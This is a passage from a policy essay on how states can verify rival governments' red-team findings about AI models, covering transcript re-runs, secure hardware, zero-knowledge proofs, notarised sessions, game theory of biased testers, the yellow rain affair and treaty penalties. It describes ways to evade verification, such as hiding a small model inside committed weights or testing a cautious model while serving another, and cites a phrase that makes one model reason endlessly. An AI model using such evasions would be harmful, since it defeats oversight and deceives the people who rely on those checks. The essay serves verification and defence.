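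Checking a sample of the host's log takes fairly little computing power. If the host has falsified 0.1% of the entries, a random sample of 3,200 has a 96% chance of including at least one false entry. Based on Cankaya's estimates, his program would need at least 30 server processors to re-run that many long exchanges in a day. Random checks would probably miss a single altered transcript among a million, but a tester who makes an accusation names the transcript, so the third party can check it directly.

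If nobody recorded the conditions that precisely, an approximate comparison may be enough. In *DiFR*, Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues (2025) feed the finished reply back into a trusted copy of the model and compare each token with the one the copy would have chosen after the same text with the same seed. More than 98% of tokens matched when the service ran the model it claimed to, even on different chips. The method detected a 4-bit compressed version of the model within 300 tokens.

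The tests covered wrong settings rather than forged text, but they could also detect a wrong seed after a few hundred tokens, and a passage typed by a person should look at least as suspicious. An exact re-run would catch a short edit, but this kind of test may miss it. If a forger changes one word in a 500-token reply, the edit may be hard to distinguish from the ten or so mismatches that rounding could cause, unless the copy of the model gave the new word a very low probability.

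The seed is essential to this check. Some other methods record a fingerprint of the model's internal calculations and compare it with a re-run. Karvonen and colleagues point out that a match doesn't show that the model wrote the text. A forger with access to the model can write a nerve-agent recipe, feed it through the model and record a valid fingerprint.

When both a signature and an exact re-run are available for a closed model, a third party can combine them:

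| Host's signature | Exact re-run on the committed weights | Most likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Valid | Same reply | The model wrote the reply and the host sent it |
| Valid | Different reply | Another model answered, or the recorded conditions are wrong |
| Missing | Same reply | The model wrote the reply, but the host's system did not sign it |
| Missing | Different reply | There is no good evidence that the model wrote the reply |

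A tester without the weights could hardly guess several hundred words exactly, so a matching re-run is strong evidence that the transcript is genuine, even if the signature is missing. But the match doesn't show how dangerous the reply is or whether the developer intended it.

Anyone can do the re-run with an open-weight model, but with a closed model the two states must settle who gets the weights. The tester won't trust a re-run on the host's own computers, and the host won't give its most valuable file to a rival. The two states could build a small data centre that both can inspect and guard. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) calls mutually trusted computing "a tall order". *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) lists such data centres as unfinished work. It also recommends interviews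 and protection for whistleblowers, which need no new technology and could reveal that a host had secretly swapped its model, because some of its engineers would know.

### Secure hardware

Some processors can run a program in a protected area, called a trusted execution environment, where even the computer's owner can't read or alter it. The processor contains a secret key that the owner can't extract, and uses it to sign an attestation, a statement of exactly which program is running.

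*Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) uses a protected area of computer hardware to test AI models. The developer loads its encrypted model into this area, and the auditor loads its encrypted test. Neither sees the other's files. The hardware runs the test and signs the result together with hashes of the model and the test. When someone later uses the model, the hardware can sign each reply together with the prompt and the model's hash. If the hardware is sound, this prevents forged replies and swapped models, and the host doesn't have to reveal its weights.

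The prototype was slow because it ran on ordinary processors instead of AI chips. It produced 1.84 tokens per second with a small, compressed Llama model, compared with 202 on an AI chip without protection. At those speeds, a 600-token reply would take more than five minutes instead of three seconds. The paper's introduction says the prototype cost 21.7 times as much as an AI chip, but its table lists $5.80 and $0.12 per 100,000 tokens, a ratio of about 48. The 21.7 figure seems to compare ordinary processors without protection to AI chips. Schnabl and colleagues expect an overhead as small as fivefold on AI chips that support protected computing, although these could not yet protect a model spread over several chips.

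Everyone also has to trust the company that made the hardware, which was Amazon in the prototype. A Chinese ministry and an American agency might each distrust an attestation from the other country's chip. The two sides could run the same test on both chips, but then a flaw in either one could expose the host's weights.

Researchers have found several ways to attack such hardware, and Scher and Thiergart doubt that existing AI chips are secure enough against a well-resourced state. If an intelligence agency extracted the key from one chip, it could sign any transcript. People would find that forgery more convincing than an unsigned one because the hardware would appear to guarantee it.

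### Zero-knowledge proofs

A zero-knowledge proof relies on mathematics instead of trust in the chip maker. The host publishes a commitment to its weights, which works much like a hash. It can then prove that a particular reply follows from those weights and a particular prompt, without revealing the weights. An innocent host could answer a forged transcript by proving what its model really replied to the same prompt with the same seed.

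A cryptographic proof of a model's output takes much longer to produce than to check. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) measured an existing system, zkLLM, on a 7-billion-parameter Llama model and found that it took 388 seconds to produce a proof and 2.4 seconds to check it. The paper's own method takes only milliseconds to commit to the calculation and 12 milliseconds to check a proof, but it checks a path through the network rather than the whole calculation, and it must disclose the weights used in that check.

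Karvonen and colleagues cite an estimate that it would take about 18 days to prove that a 13-billion-parameter model produced a given 2,000-token reply. The estimate assumes a separate proof for every token. A host that proved the finished reply in a single pass might need much less time, and it would need to prove only disputed replies.

Most of these systems also prove the output of a version of the model that calculates with whole numbers, while the real service uses rounded decimals. Song points out that the two versions can choose different words when the top candidates have nearly equal scores, so an honest host may be unable to prove that its model produced a genuine reply. His system, described in a November 2026 preprint, is designed to work with the real service's arithmetic. It took about 450 seconds to produce a proof for a very small model with 0.6 billion parameters.

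The default settings of Song's system would be useless against forgery because they allow a provider to replace just under half the tokens in every reply and still pass. They suit his purpose, which is to catch companies that save money by secretly running a cheaper model, and he states that the guarantee does not cover small changes to the output. But in a dispute over a transcript, deleting the word "not" could reverse a reply's meaning. Lowering the limit to 10% makes the proof take about 6.6 times as much computation and would still allow almost 50 altered tokens in a 500-token reply.

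Gong, Liu and Li (2026) show in *Hollow-LLM Attack* how a dishonest company can hide a small model inside the weights of a large one, and so produce valid proofs for the large model while doing only the small one's work. The proofs only link a reply to the weights the company committed to, and nobody has checked what those weights are. Similarly, a host in a red-team test could commit to an unusually cautious model, prove that every reply came from it, and sell the public a different one. To prevent this, the agreement would have to require the same commitment for the public service.

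### Proof that a web service sent a reply

These methods need the host's help, but governments today test each other's models without being invited. A tester with an ordinary account can try to prove that the host's website sent a particular reply.

An ordinary secure web connection assures the tester that a reply came from the host's server, but it doesn't prove that to anyone else. The tester's computer holds the same session keys as the server, so it could encrypt an invented reply that looked just as authentic.

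*VET Your Agent* (2025) describes a solution in which the tester and a notary must open the connection to the server together. Only the tester can read the conversation. At the end, the notary signs a commitment to the transcript, and the tester can later reveal all or part of the transcript to a third party. *Binding Agent ID* (2025) outlines a related proof in which the tester records the session and then proves that certain words appeared in the server's reply. This proof would also need an outside witness to guard against a dishonest tester, because the tester holds the keys.

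The notary must take part in encrypting every session, which makes the test slower. A third party must also trust that the notary is not working with the tester, since together they could forge a conversation. A scientific academy in a neutral country would be a better notary than a company in the tester's capital. The third party should insist on seeing the whole conversation. Otherwise, the tester could reveal a shocking reply and hide the earlier message telling the model to write a scene for a novel.

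The proof shows that the host's service sent the reply, but not which model wrote it. If the host admits that its service sent the reply but says it came from an old version of the model, the proof can't confirm or refute that claim.

### Comparing two services

A statistical comparison can help show whether a host has swapped its model. If two services run the same model with the same settings, replies from different services should be about as similar as replies from the same service. A checker can test this by collecting many replies from both. Karvonen and colleagues describe another test, which draws one reply to each prompt from the suspect service and typically 100 from a trusted copy. If the models are the same, the suspect replies should rank high, low and in between among the trusted ones about equally often.

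*One Token Is Enough* (2026) cites a study that applied such tests to 31 commercial services offering Llama models. Replies from 11 of them were statistically incompatible with the published weights. The paper itself investigates whether one-token answers to trivial questions are enough to identify a model, which would make checks much cheaper.

A mismatch doesn't prove that anyone cheated. Karvonen and colleagues mention a bug at Anthropic that degraded its models for weeks before the company found it. Some companies hosting the Chinese model Kimi K2 also matched the reference version only 61–72% of the time on a rough measure of tool use.

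A match doesn't prove that the host left the model unchanged either. A host that had repaired only its model's answers about nerve agents would pass a test made up of geography questions. The checker should use prompts close to the disputed one and send them from accounts that the host doesn't recognise. To show that the host changed the model after an accusation, the tester also needs replies from before the accusation. Those replies could be forged too, unless the host or a notary signed them at the time.

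### What a failed re-run proves

If nobody recorded the seed, a third party can't reproduce a particular reply and can only check how often the model fails. How much that check proves depends on the failure rate the tester claimed.

If a tester claims a failure rate of 30%, but 100 fair re-runs produce only two failures, chance can't explain the gap. At a true rate of 30%, the probability of two or fewer failures would be about three in ten trillion. Either the tester's figure is wrong, or the model or the conditions have changed. But the two failures show that the tester did not invent the problem. They fit a true rate between about 0.2% and 7%, so if neither the model nor the conditions changed, the third party should call the finding exaggerated, not fabricated.

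The re-runs are fair only if they use the same settings, grader and mixture of requests. Suppose the claimed 30% failure rate came from ten requests, of which three always produced a failure and seven never did. A host that re-ran only those seven would see no failures and learn nothing about the claim.

The tester's own number of attempts matters too. Chance can't explain the gap between its results and the re-runs if 300 of its 1,000 attempts succeeded, but it might if three of ten did. If the true rate was the same in both tests, a tester making ten attempts would beat the re-runs by at least this much about one time in 200. That is suspicious, but a third party that reviews hundreds of findings should expect to see it occasionally from honest testers.

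Rare failures are much harder to check. If a model fails on average once in 10,000 attempts, as in the earlier nerve-agent example, the third party has a 37% chance of missing the failure in 10,000 attempts. It would need about 30,000 attempts for a 95% chance of seeing the failure at least once. If both sides had kept the full record, the third party could settle whether the model gave the disputed reply by re-running a single attempt.

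## How much weight a rival's claim deserves

A small country's health ministry can't make 30,000 attempts to check one rare failure, and with a closed model it can't make any unless the host cooperates. It may still have to choose a supplier next month, so it must decide how much to believe a tester that has reasons to mislead it. Economists have studied this kind of problem since the early 1980s, and their answers depend mainly on whether the listener can check the claim and how much lying would hurt the speaker.

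### Claims that nobody can check

Suppose first that the tester can claim anything without penalty, and that nobody can check. Crawford and Sobel (1982), in *Strategic Information Transmission*, modelled this case with a well-informed sender and a receiver whose decision affects them both. In their model, if the two want different decisions, the sender won't report exactly what it knows. At best, it divides the possibilities into a few ranges and reveals which range the truth is in.

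Suppose a model's danger is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 100. The ministry wants precautions that match the danger, while the tester wants them ten points stricter. For each, the harm from a wrong decision grows with the square of its distance from the precautions they want. If the ministry believed the tester's exact figures, the tester would add ten to each. The ministry would then start subtracting ten, the tester would add more, and the figures would soon be useless as a measure of danger.

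Two vague words can still be informative, however. The tester calls any danger below 30 "low" and anything above it "high", and the ministry sets its precautions at the middle of the reported range, 15 or 65. If the danger is 20, the tester would like precautions of 30. It truthfully says "low", because 15 is closer to 30 than 65 is. A tester with a bias of one point could use up to seven such words. If the bias were 25 points or more, the ministry would learn nothing from the tester's words.

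Crawford and Sobel concluded that talk is more informative when the two sides' interests are closer. According to *Cheap Talk*, a set of MIT OpenCourseWare lecture notes, the sender can reveal everything if the two sides want exactly the same thing, and the receiver gains nothing by listening if their interests are exactly opposed. A rival state and a foreign health ministry usually fall in between. Neither wants a model to help terrorists make nerve agents, but the rival gains if the ministry buys from the rival's companies.

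The theorem still holds, although *Corrigendum to Crawford and Sobel (1982) "Strategic Information Transmission"* (Kono and Kandori, 2021) corrected its proof. It makes the demanding assumptions that the tester knows the truth and that the ministry knows how large the tester's bias is. A real ministry can only guess at the size of that bias.

### Evidence that the tester can show or hide

A second line of theory assumes that the speaker can withhold evidence but can't falsify it. A tester whose transcripts carry the host's signature is in roughly this position. Kartik (2008), in *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs*, traces this line of theory to 1981 papers by Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom.

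In these models, readers can learn as much from a tester's silence as from a disclosure. Suppose a tester holds a verified score from 0 to 10 for how badly an AI model failed, and wants the model to look bad. A tester with a 10 will show it. Readers will then assume that a silent tester has a score between 0 and 9, or 4.5 on average, so a tester with a 5 or more also does better by showing it. That lowers the average for silent testers to 2, so a tester with a 3 or a 4 shows it too. This continues until only a tester with a 0 has no reason to disclose, and readers can treat silence as a clean result.

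This works only if readers know that the score exists, which way the tester leans, and that showing the score has no downside. In AI testing, all three conditions can fail. The tester may never have run the test, or it may be unable to publish a transcript without teaching criminals the attack. If it wants to keep a flaw for its spies, its silence may mean that the score is a 10.

In 1986 Paul Milgrom and John Roberts studied how readers can learn from parties with a stake in what they conclude. A sceptical reader who knows what evidence to ask for may need only one such party. A less expert reader can still reach the truth if the parties' interests are sufficiently opposed, because each gains by showing what the other hides, but this requires each party to have the evidence. If a tester publishes 40 alarming transcripts out of 10,000 attempts, the model's developer can publish the other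 9,960 if it hosted the tests and kept a log, but not if the tester ran the weights privately.

### Exaggeration that listeners expect

Most lies are possible but have some downside for the liar, and Kartik assumes that this downside grows with the size of the lie. It may come from random checks followed by penalties, from the work of falsifying evidence, or from a dislike of lying itself. In his model almost every speaker exaggerates, but the listener isn't systematically fooled because it expects this and adjusts. He compares the result to the inflated recommendations of stock analysts whose firms do business with the companies they rate.

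To simplify, suppose everyone expects testers to add 20 percentage points to the failure rates they find. A tester that finds a rate of 50% announces 70%, and readers subtract 20, so the exaggeration deceives nobody. But an honest tester that announced 50% would seem to have found 30%, which puts it at a disadvantage.

But the scale stops at 100%, so testers that found 85% and 95% will both announce 100%, and readers can't tell them apart. Inflation destroys the most information about the worst failures, which are the ones a third party most needs to rank. Kartik's speakers come close to telling the truth as the penalty for lying grows, but as it shrinks toward zero, their claims become extremely inflated and more of them sound alike.

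The model also assumes that the listener knows the speaker's incentives. A minister who reads only a headline won't subtract anything, while an official who automatically subtracts 20 points from an honest report will underestimate the danger.

### The same accusation from two testers

Bayes' rule shows how much a report should change a reader's mind. Suppose 200 of every 1,000 models have a serious failure, so the chance that a given model has one is 20% before any test. A neutral tester reports a failure in 70% of the models that have one and 5% of those that don't. Across 1,000 models, that makes 140 true reports and 40 false ones, so a report raises the chance to 140/180, or 78%.

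A rival searches harder and reports a failure in 95% of the models that have one, but also in 60% of the models that don't. That produces 190 true reports and 480 false ones, so a reported failure raises the chance that a model has one from 20% to only 28%. The rival's clean report is more informative than the neutral tester's, because only 10 of the 330 models the rival clears have a failure.

Now suppose that someone must replicate every accusation before it counts, and that this cuts the rival's false accusations to 5%.

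| Tester | Chance of a failure after an accusation | Chance of a failure after a clean report |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 78% | 7% |
| Rival, unchecked | 28% | 3% |
| Rival, with compulsory replication | 83% | 1% |

Replication makes the rival a better source than the neutral tester, because the rival still searches harder. This assumes that replication never rejects a real finding. If it rejected one in five real findings, the rival's accusation would raise the chance that the model has the failure to 79%, and its clean report would lower it to about 6%. All these rates are invented for illustration, and nobody has measured them for a government red team.

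### Why surprising advice can be worth more

In 1985 the political scientist Randall Calvert examined how a rational decision maker should use imperfect advice. He concluded that seeking out advisers who share one's leaning can be reasonable, even if they are no easier to consult. Myers (1998), in *When biased advice is a good thing*, applies his argument to foreign policy. She argues that a biased adviser who makes an unexpected recommendation can give a leader a warning that a neutral adviser can't.

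The table shows why. Suppose a cautious ministry will buy a model only if it puts the chance of a serious failure below 5%, and its current estimate is 20%. A neutral tester's clean report lowers the estimate only to 7%, so nothing that tester reports can change the ministry's decision to refuse. The rival's clean report lowers it to 3%, and the ministry buys. A bolder ministry that refuses only above 50% should instead ignore the rival's unchecked accusations and listen to the neutral tester.

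*The Choice of Political Advisors* (Migrow, Park and Squintani, 2025) studies a leader who can consult a loyal but less informed adviser and a better-informed but more biased expert. In some cases the leader does better to drop the loyal adviser, because that keeps the expert truthful. If the expert's bias grows further, the leader should eventually drop the expert instead.

### When a clean report hides an attack

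The rival's clean report is reassuring only if the rival would have published any failure it found. Suppose it keeps half of the real failures it finds for its intelligence agencies and issues clean reports on those models. It then clears 105 dangerous models and the same 320 safe ones, so a clean report raises the chance of a failure from 20% to 25%. Only 95 of its 575 accusations are true, so an accusation lowers the chance from 20% to 17%.

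A rival's reports become uninformative when it hides about 37% of the real failures it finds. A third party can't observe that percentage, but it can consider how useful a hidden attack would be to the rival. If a ministry is about to install the model and the rival's intelligence agencies would like to read that ministry's mail, a clean report from the rival deserves little weight.

A shared log protects against hidden findings better than replicating accusations does, because the host's copy would include the successful attack. Nobody can replicate a finding that the tester never reported. Even with replication, a clean report from a rival that hides half its findings leaves a 12% chance of a failure, compared with 1% if the rival reported everything it found.

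### Findings against interest

A finding against interest can be a clean report from a rival with nothing to hide or an admission of failure by the host's side. Suppose an institute in the host country dislikes embarrassing its own industry. It reports a failure in only 30% of the models that have one, and falsely reports one in just 1% of safe models. If it reports a failure, the chance that the model has that failure rises to 88%. If the rival independently reports the same failure, the chance rises only a little further, to 92%. If the institute reports nothing, the chance falls only to 15%.

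However, interests are easy to misjudge. The institute may want a bigger budget, or its ministry may want a reason to discipline a company. A third party should ask who inside the host country gains from an admission before treating it as reluctant.

### Questions to ask about a finding

Since nobody can look up a tester's error rates, a host or third party has to estimate them from how the tester behaved. Five questions help:

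1. Did the tester fix its method in advance? Suppose it can choose afterwards among 18 independent definitions of failure, each of which wrongly condemns a safe model 5% of the time. At least one will do so about 60% of the time. A rival could thus reach the false-accusation rate in the example without inventing anything.
2. Did it disclose all its attempts? This matters for clean reports too, because a clean result from 50 attempts says little about a failure that occurs once in 1,000.
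3. Did it put its own country's model through the same test, with the same effort? If both models fail equally often, the finding is a reason to be careful with AI models, but not a reason to prefer one supplier.
4. Does the result replicate when somebody else runs the test?
5. Do parties with opposed interests agree, and did each collect its own evidence? Ten governments that rely on one laboratory have one result between them.

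A tester may have a good reason not to publish an attack, but it can still show the attack to the host and a third party in confidence. A refusal to show anyone should therefore count against its claim. The same standard applies to a host that announces its own model passed.

### CAICT's tests of Chinese models

Chinese tests could support American claims about Chinese models. The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a research institute under the industry ministry, has run an AI safety benchmark since April 2024. *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations*, an issue of political scientist Jeffrey Ding's newsletter ChinAI, describes some of the results.

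In July 2025 CAICT published an assessment of 15 coding models: nine from Alibaba's Qwen family, four from Zhipu's GLM family and two from DeepSeek. It rated two as high risk, nine as medium, three as low and one as "controllable", its best category. It also reported that harmful output from a Chinese reasoning model released in 2025 rose by 200% under attack. In a joint test with the Chinese company Ant Group, 6% of the reasoning of DeepSeek's R1 involved sensitive categories.

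These results support the general American claim that attackers could get some Chinese models of 2025 to misbehave, but they can't confirm the American figures. CAISI, the American testing office, reported that DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94% of malicious requests under a jailbreak. CAICT reported its 200% rise without giving the underlying rates or naming the model, and a risk category can't be converted into an attack success rate. "Sensitive" content in China may also include political topics that an American grader would ignore, and CAICT's 15 models included no American ones for comparison. CAISI's later assessment covered GLM-5.2, which is newer than any model in CAICT's 2025 round.

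The newsletter also reports a finding by researchers at Peking University that the Chinese phrase for "the distance between two paths in a tree" could make R1 reason endlessly. This finding is much easier to use because anyone with a copy of the same version can type in the phrase and check.

It is also unclear how far CAICT's findings go against its interests. The institute runs its tests with an industry alliance and issues certificates, which gives it a reason to keep companies happy, and it leaves most results anonymous. For the 2026 round, it invited companies to register for tests planned for June and July and promised to publicise the results. A company that expects a bad result may not sign up. But the institute does publish unflattering results. ChinAI's *AI Safety/Security Governance Research Report (CAICT 2025)* notes that all fifteen models in one of its tests made things up more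 than 10% of the time.

CAICT could make its results far more useful to outsiders by naming the model versions and publishing the rates before and after the attack.

### The yellow rain accusation

A Cold War accusation by the United States shows what happens when a government speaks before anyone has asked these questions. On 13 September 1981, Secretary of State Alexander Haig said in West Berlin that the United States had physical evidence of a new kind of weapon in Southeast Asia. He accused the Soviet Union of supplying communist forces in Laos and Cambodia with mycotoxins, which are poisons made by fungi (Tucker 2001, *The "Yellow Rain" Controversy*). Using them would have violated a 1925 ban on chemical and biological warfare, and supplying them would have violated a 1972 treaty.

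Much of the testimony came from Hmong refugees, members of a mountain people from Laos whom the CIA had recruited to fight the communists. Many described aircraft releasing a yellow substance that fell like rain, followed by vomiting, bleeding and death. They also handed in leaves and stones with yellow spots.

The suspicion was reasonable. In July 1981 Sharon Watson, an American military toxicologist, noticed that the refugees' symptoms resembled poisoning by trichothecenes, a family of mycotoxins. A University of Minnesota laboratory then found three trichothecenes in leaves and stems from Cambodia, and none in a comparison sample. The Soviet Union was also secretly running a huge biological weapons programme, although nobody has found evidence that it included these toxins.

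A government scientist protested that publishing would be "ill advised" because nobody had confirmed the tests. The Los Angeles Times (1987) reported that Richard Burt, a senior State Department official, overruled her and sent the document to Haig for the speech. Haig's detailed report of March 1982, *Chemical Warfare in Southeast Asia and Afghanistan*, nevertheless described its conclusions as "fully shared by all relevant agencies".

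### The laboratories that found no toxins

Nearly all the toxin results came from the Minnesota laboratory, which had worked with large amounts of the same toxins for years. Meselson and Robinson (2008) explain in *The Yellow Rain Affair* that the laboratory was looking for traces as small as a few parts per billion, so a little residue from that work on a glass could produce a false positive.

One other laboratory did report the toxins. Joseph Rosen, a food scientist at Rutgers University, found trichothecenes in a yellow sample that ABC News had brought back from Thailand. Tucker reports that Rosen and the Minnesota laboratory also separately found high levels in autopsy tissue from an alleged victim in Cambodia. Meselson, a Harvard biochemist, and his colleagues thought both laboratories' detections in yellow rain samples were probably false positives, partly because neither had tested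 adequate comparison samples at the same time.

Government defence laboratories could not confirm the toxins. The US Army's chemical laboratory found no trichothecenes in 251 environmental samples. Britain's defence laboratory at Porton Down found none in about 70, and Swedish and French laboratories found none either. A Minnesota laboratory had reported its highest level of the toxin T-2, 143 parts per million, in a yellow material from Laos. The American and British laboratories tested portions of the same material and found none, though they could have detected a few parts per million.

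Defenders of the charge replied that the toxins had decayed in storage. A US Navy researcher gave them some support by finding that trichothecenes vanished from leaves in less than a week. Meselson and Robinson answer that pure T-2 is stable and that nobody has shown that it would decay under the laboratories' storage conditions. The decay explanation also creates a problem for the original result, because the material with the highest toxin level was already seven months old when it went to Minnesota.

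The blood and urine tests had a similar weakness. Most refugees from Laos reached Thailand weeks after the alleged attacks, but Army experiments on monkeys found that the main trace of T-2 in the blood was useful as evidence for only about six hours. The Haig report and its successor said that comparison samples contained no toxins, but an internal military report of April 1987 listed positive results for 24 of 146 comparison subjects, or 16%, and concluded that the samples could not be used as evidence.

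Samples from the alleged victims had tested positive more often, nearly 40% of the time in one set of about 80. The gap may reflect differences in testing, because the laboratory's published work doesn't show that it tested both groups in the same way at the same time. Some of the toxin may also have come from mouldy food, as Meselson once suggested. In the autopsy, the levels were highest in the stomach and gut, which fits that explanation, but the man could also have inhaled the toxin and then swallowed it. Canadian scientists found traces in 5 of 270 Thais who had never claimed to be victims.

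### Pollen and bees

In January 1982 a scientist at Porton Down examined a yellow sample under a microscope and found that it was mainly pollen. Laboratories in several countries later examined a hundred or more samples, and all of them were mainly pollen too. American officials adapted their theory to fit this finding. At a press briefing in November 1982, Watson suggested that the pollen helped carry the toxin into the lungs and called the result a "clever mixture", but the samples did not tend to form breathable dust.

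Joan Nowicke, a pollen expert at the Smithsonian Institution, found that the pollen came from plant families common in Southeast Asia. No two spots contained the same mixture, even on one leaf, which would be strange for a factory product. In April 1983 Thomas Seeley, a zoologist at Yale who had studied Asian honeybees, heard a description of the spots and recognised them as bee faeces. The pollen grains were hollow, as they are after a bee has digested them.

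Nobody in the dispute yet knew whether Asian honeybees could produce anything like rain. In March 1984 Meselson, Seeley and a Thai bee expert watched a swarm near Chiang Mai, flying too high to see easily, drop hundreds of thousands of yellow spots over an acre or more. A month later an official American team saw the same thing, including one shower that fell on the team's doctor. The second observation matters because Meselson and Seeley had a theory to defend.

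### Witnesses and the United Nations

American interviewers asked leading questions, and their interpreters selected only refugees who said they had witnessed attacks, much as a red team might publish only its successful attempts. The anthropologist Jeanne Guillemin reviewed 217 interviews and found that only five people had described the full set of symptoms in Haig's report.

The official team that saw the bees began work in Thailand in November 1983. It re-interviewed some of the refugees and questioned others who had been in the same places. A man who had claimed to see a gas attack "with his own eyes" now said that others had told him about it. A resistance leader had lived for eight years on the mountain where most of the attacks in Laos supposedly took place, and had never seen one. In November 1985 the team reported to Washington that the information was "too incomplete or implausible"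 to support conclusions, but the government never acknowledged this publicly.

The United Nations set up a group of experts in December 1980, but Laos and Vietnam refused to let it in. The Christian Science Monitor's *For the Record (6)* (1981) reported that by November 1981 the group could neither confirm nor refute the charge. A year later the group concluded that nobody had proven the allegations, but that it "could not disregard the circumstantial evidence" for some kind of toxic chemical. The refusal of access proved little, since both governments had an ugly war to hide even if they used no toxins.

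Support from other governments was less independent than it looked. In December 1982 the British minister Douglas Hurd fully endorsed the American position, eleven months after British scientists had found the pollen. Agreement between opponents confirms a measurement only if each side has made its own. The Soviet government had every reason to challenge the toxin results, but it accepted them and blamed the toxins on American defoliation during the Vietnam War. Defence laboratories in four countries could not find the toxins.

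### Those who still defend the charge

Katz and Singer (2007), in *Can an attribution assessment be made for Yellow Rain?*, found that the evidence "strongly supports" the use of chemical or biological weapons, but could not reach a definitive judgment. Several of the original analysts, including Watson, still defended the toxin charge when Tucker wrote in 2001.

They point out that similar reports came from places far apart, that animals and plants supposedly died too, and that bees had always lived in Southeast Asia but only people in war zones reported attacks. An episode in China is good evidence against the last argument. In 1976 yellow showers fell on Jiangsu province, which was at peace, and some villagers there also thought aircraft were spraying poison. Scientists from Nanjing University found pollen and identified the bees a year later.

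According to The Harvard Crimson's *Prof Renews Yellow Rain Controversy*, Chester Mirocha, who ran the Minnesota tests, objected that the bees were irrelevant because the leaves on which he found toxin had no yellow spots. But Tucker describes yellow spots on the first leaves that tested positive, and the sample with the most toxin was a yellow material full of pollen.

Testimony from a defector who had an incentive to support the toxin theory also counts against it. Kenneth Alibek, a senior official in the Soviet biological weapons programme, defected to the United States in 1992 and revealed a great deal about the programme. He could easily have confirmed the American charge, but he said he could not imagine that anyone had made large amounts of mycotoxins without his knowledge. He admitted, however, that he wasn't familiar with the chemical weapons programme.

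The yellow spots were almost certainly bee faeces, and the toxin charge was very probably wrong. It is harder to rule out that Laotian or Vietnamese troops sometimes used another chemical. Tear gas is quite likely, and Tucker mentions American reports from 1968 and 1969 of an unidentified incapacitating agent in Vietnam.

Douglas Feith, a former Reagan administration official, defended speaking out early, arguing that waiting for certain proof would have put thousands of lives at risk. He was right that delay can do harm. *Weapons of War or Ravages of Nature* (1992) points out that a strict standard of proof lets some violators escape, while a loose one condemns some innocent countries. Tucker suggests a lower standard for voicing concern than for punishment. In the earlier example, a neutral tester's accusation, at 78%, might justify requesting access but not imposing sanctions.

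The United States ignored that distinction in August 1998, when it fired cruise missiles at a Sudanese pharmaceutical factory that it accused of making a nerve agent. The published physical evidence was one soil sample, which no laboratory in a neutral country had confirmed.

### How long the answers took

Four questions did most of the damage to the yellow rain charge:

| Question | Answer | Time after Haig's speech |
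|---|---|---|
| What else could have made the yellow spots? | Bees | 4 months to find pollen, 19 to identify bee faeces |
| Can other laboratories find the toxins? | One university laboratory did, but the American, British, Swedish and French defence laboratories did not | Within 16 months for the first American and British tests |
| Do witnesses repeat their stories when questioned carefully? | Often not | 28 months |
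| Did people who reported no attack also test positive? | Yes, 24 of 146 | 67 months |

The public usually learned of the evidence later than the government did. Officials did not disclose the pollen finding for ten months, and the team's interviews came out only after Meselson and his colleagues began to obtain declassified telegrams in 1986. Robinson, Guillemin and Meselson (1987) used the telegrams in *Yellow Rain* to argue that the case had collapsed, but the administration repeated the charge to Congress that year.

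The question about the spots was the easiest to answer. American investigators had yellow samples from 1979 onwards, so they could have found the pollen two years before Haig spoke.

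## Rules that make false accusations costly

The United States faced no formal penalty for the yellow rain accusation. States that sign an AI agreement could penalize false accusations. The penalty needed to deter them depends on how much the accuser gains and how likely someone is to expose the accusation as false.

Let *G* be the accuser's gain if a false claim stands, *q* the chance that somebody refutes it, *r* the gain that is left after a refutation, and *P* the penalty. The accuser has a 1 − *q* chance of gaining *G*. Otherwise it keeps *r* and pays *P*. A false claim therefore pays when:

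(1 − *q*)*G* + *qr* > *qP*

To deter the claim, *P* has to be larger than *r* + *G*(1 − *q*)/*q*. If *G* is 10, the penalty must exceed these amounts:

| Chance of refutation | If 4 is left after refutation | If 1 is left after refutation |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 14 | 11 |
| 90% | 5.1 | 2.1 |
| 100% | 4 | 1 |

Better checking greatly reduces the penalty needed to deter false claims, but never below *r*. Without a penalty, a false claim benefits the accuser even if it is certain to be refuted, as long as some of the gain survives the refutation.

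The propaganda that survives refutation, *r*, is the hardest term to reduce. Two governments can raise *q* by keeping better records of their tests and *P* by agreeing on a harsher penalty. But *r* depends on newspaper readers and foreign officials who never signed the agreement and may never hear the refutation. An agreement could require the accuser to publish a correction as prominently as the accusation, although a correction also reminds people of the charge.

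### Penalties in two arms-control treaties

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, lets any member request a "challenge inspection" of a site in another member's territory. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) sends inspectors at short notice, and the accused country has no right to refuse. Under Article IX, the OPCW's Executive Council has 12 hours to stop an inspection if it finds the request "frivolous, abusive or clearly beyond the scope" of the convention. Stopping one takes the votes of three-quarters of all the council's members, and neither the accuser nor the accused may vote. After an inspection, the council reviews whether the accuser abused its right to request one. If it did, the council must consider making the accuser pay some of the cost.

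In *The challenge inspection system of the Chemical Weapons Convention*, Masahiko Asada calls this a "red light" procedure because the council votes to stop an inspection rather than to approve one. Stopping an inspection takes the votes of 31 of the council's 41 members, so anyone who abstains or stays away in effect supports it. Asada concludes that an inspection would follow a request almost automatically.

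Article IV of the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty (text published by Justice Canada) allows an inspection only if at least 30 members of the treaty's Executive Council vote for it within 96 hours of the request. The accusing state must base its request on data from the treaty's monitoring stations or on its own technical intelligence. If the council rejects a request as frivolous or abusive, or ends an inspection for that reason, it can charge the accusing state for the preparations and suspend its rights to request inspections and to sit on the council.

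If 20 council members supported an inspection, 20 opposed it and the rest abstained, the voting rules would allow a chemical inspection but not a nuclear one. The chemical rule therefore gives more protection to an accuser with a true but unpopular claim, but less to an innocent host.

Charging the accuser for an inspection is a weak deterrent. Suppose a false claim about an AI model is worth $10 billion to the accuser, and still worth $4 billion if refuted. Even with a 90% chance of refutation, the penalty for a refuted claim would have to exceed $5 billion to deter the accuser. The entire annual budget of the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) is €83 million ($91 million), according to The Straits Times' *US arrears leave chemical weapons watchdog facing budget crisis* (2026). Suspending the accuser's right to request inspections could be a stronger deterrent, since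 the accuser may need that right later.

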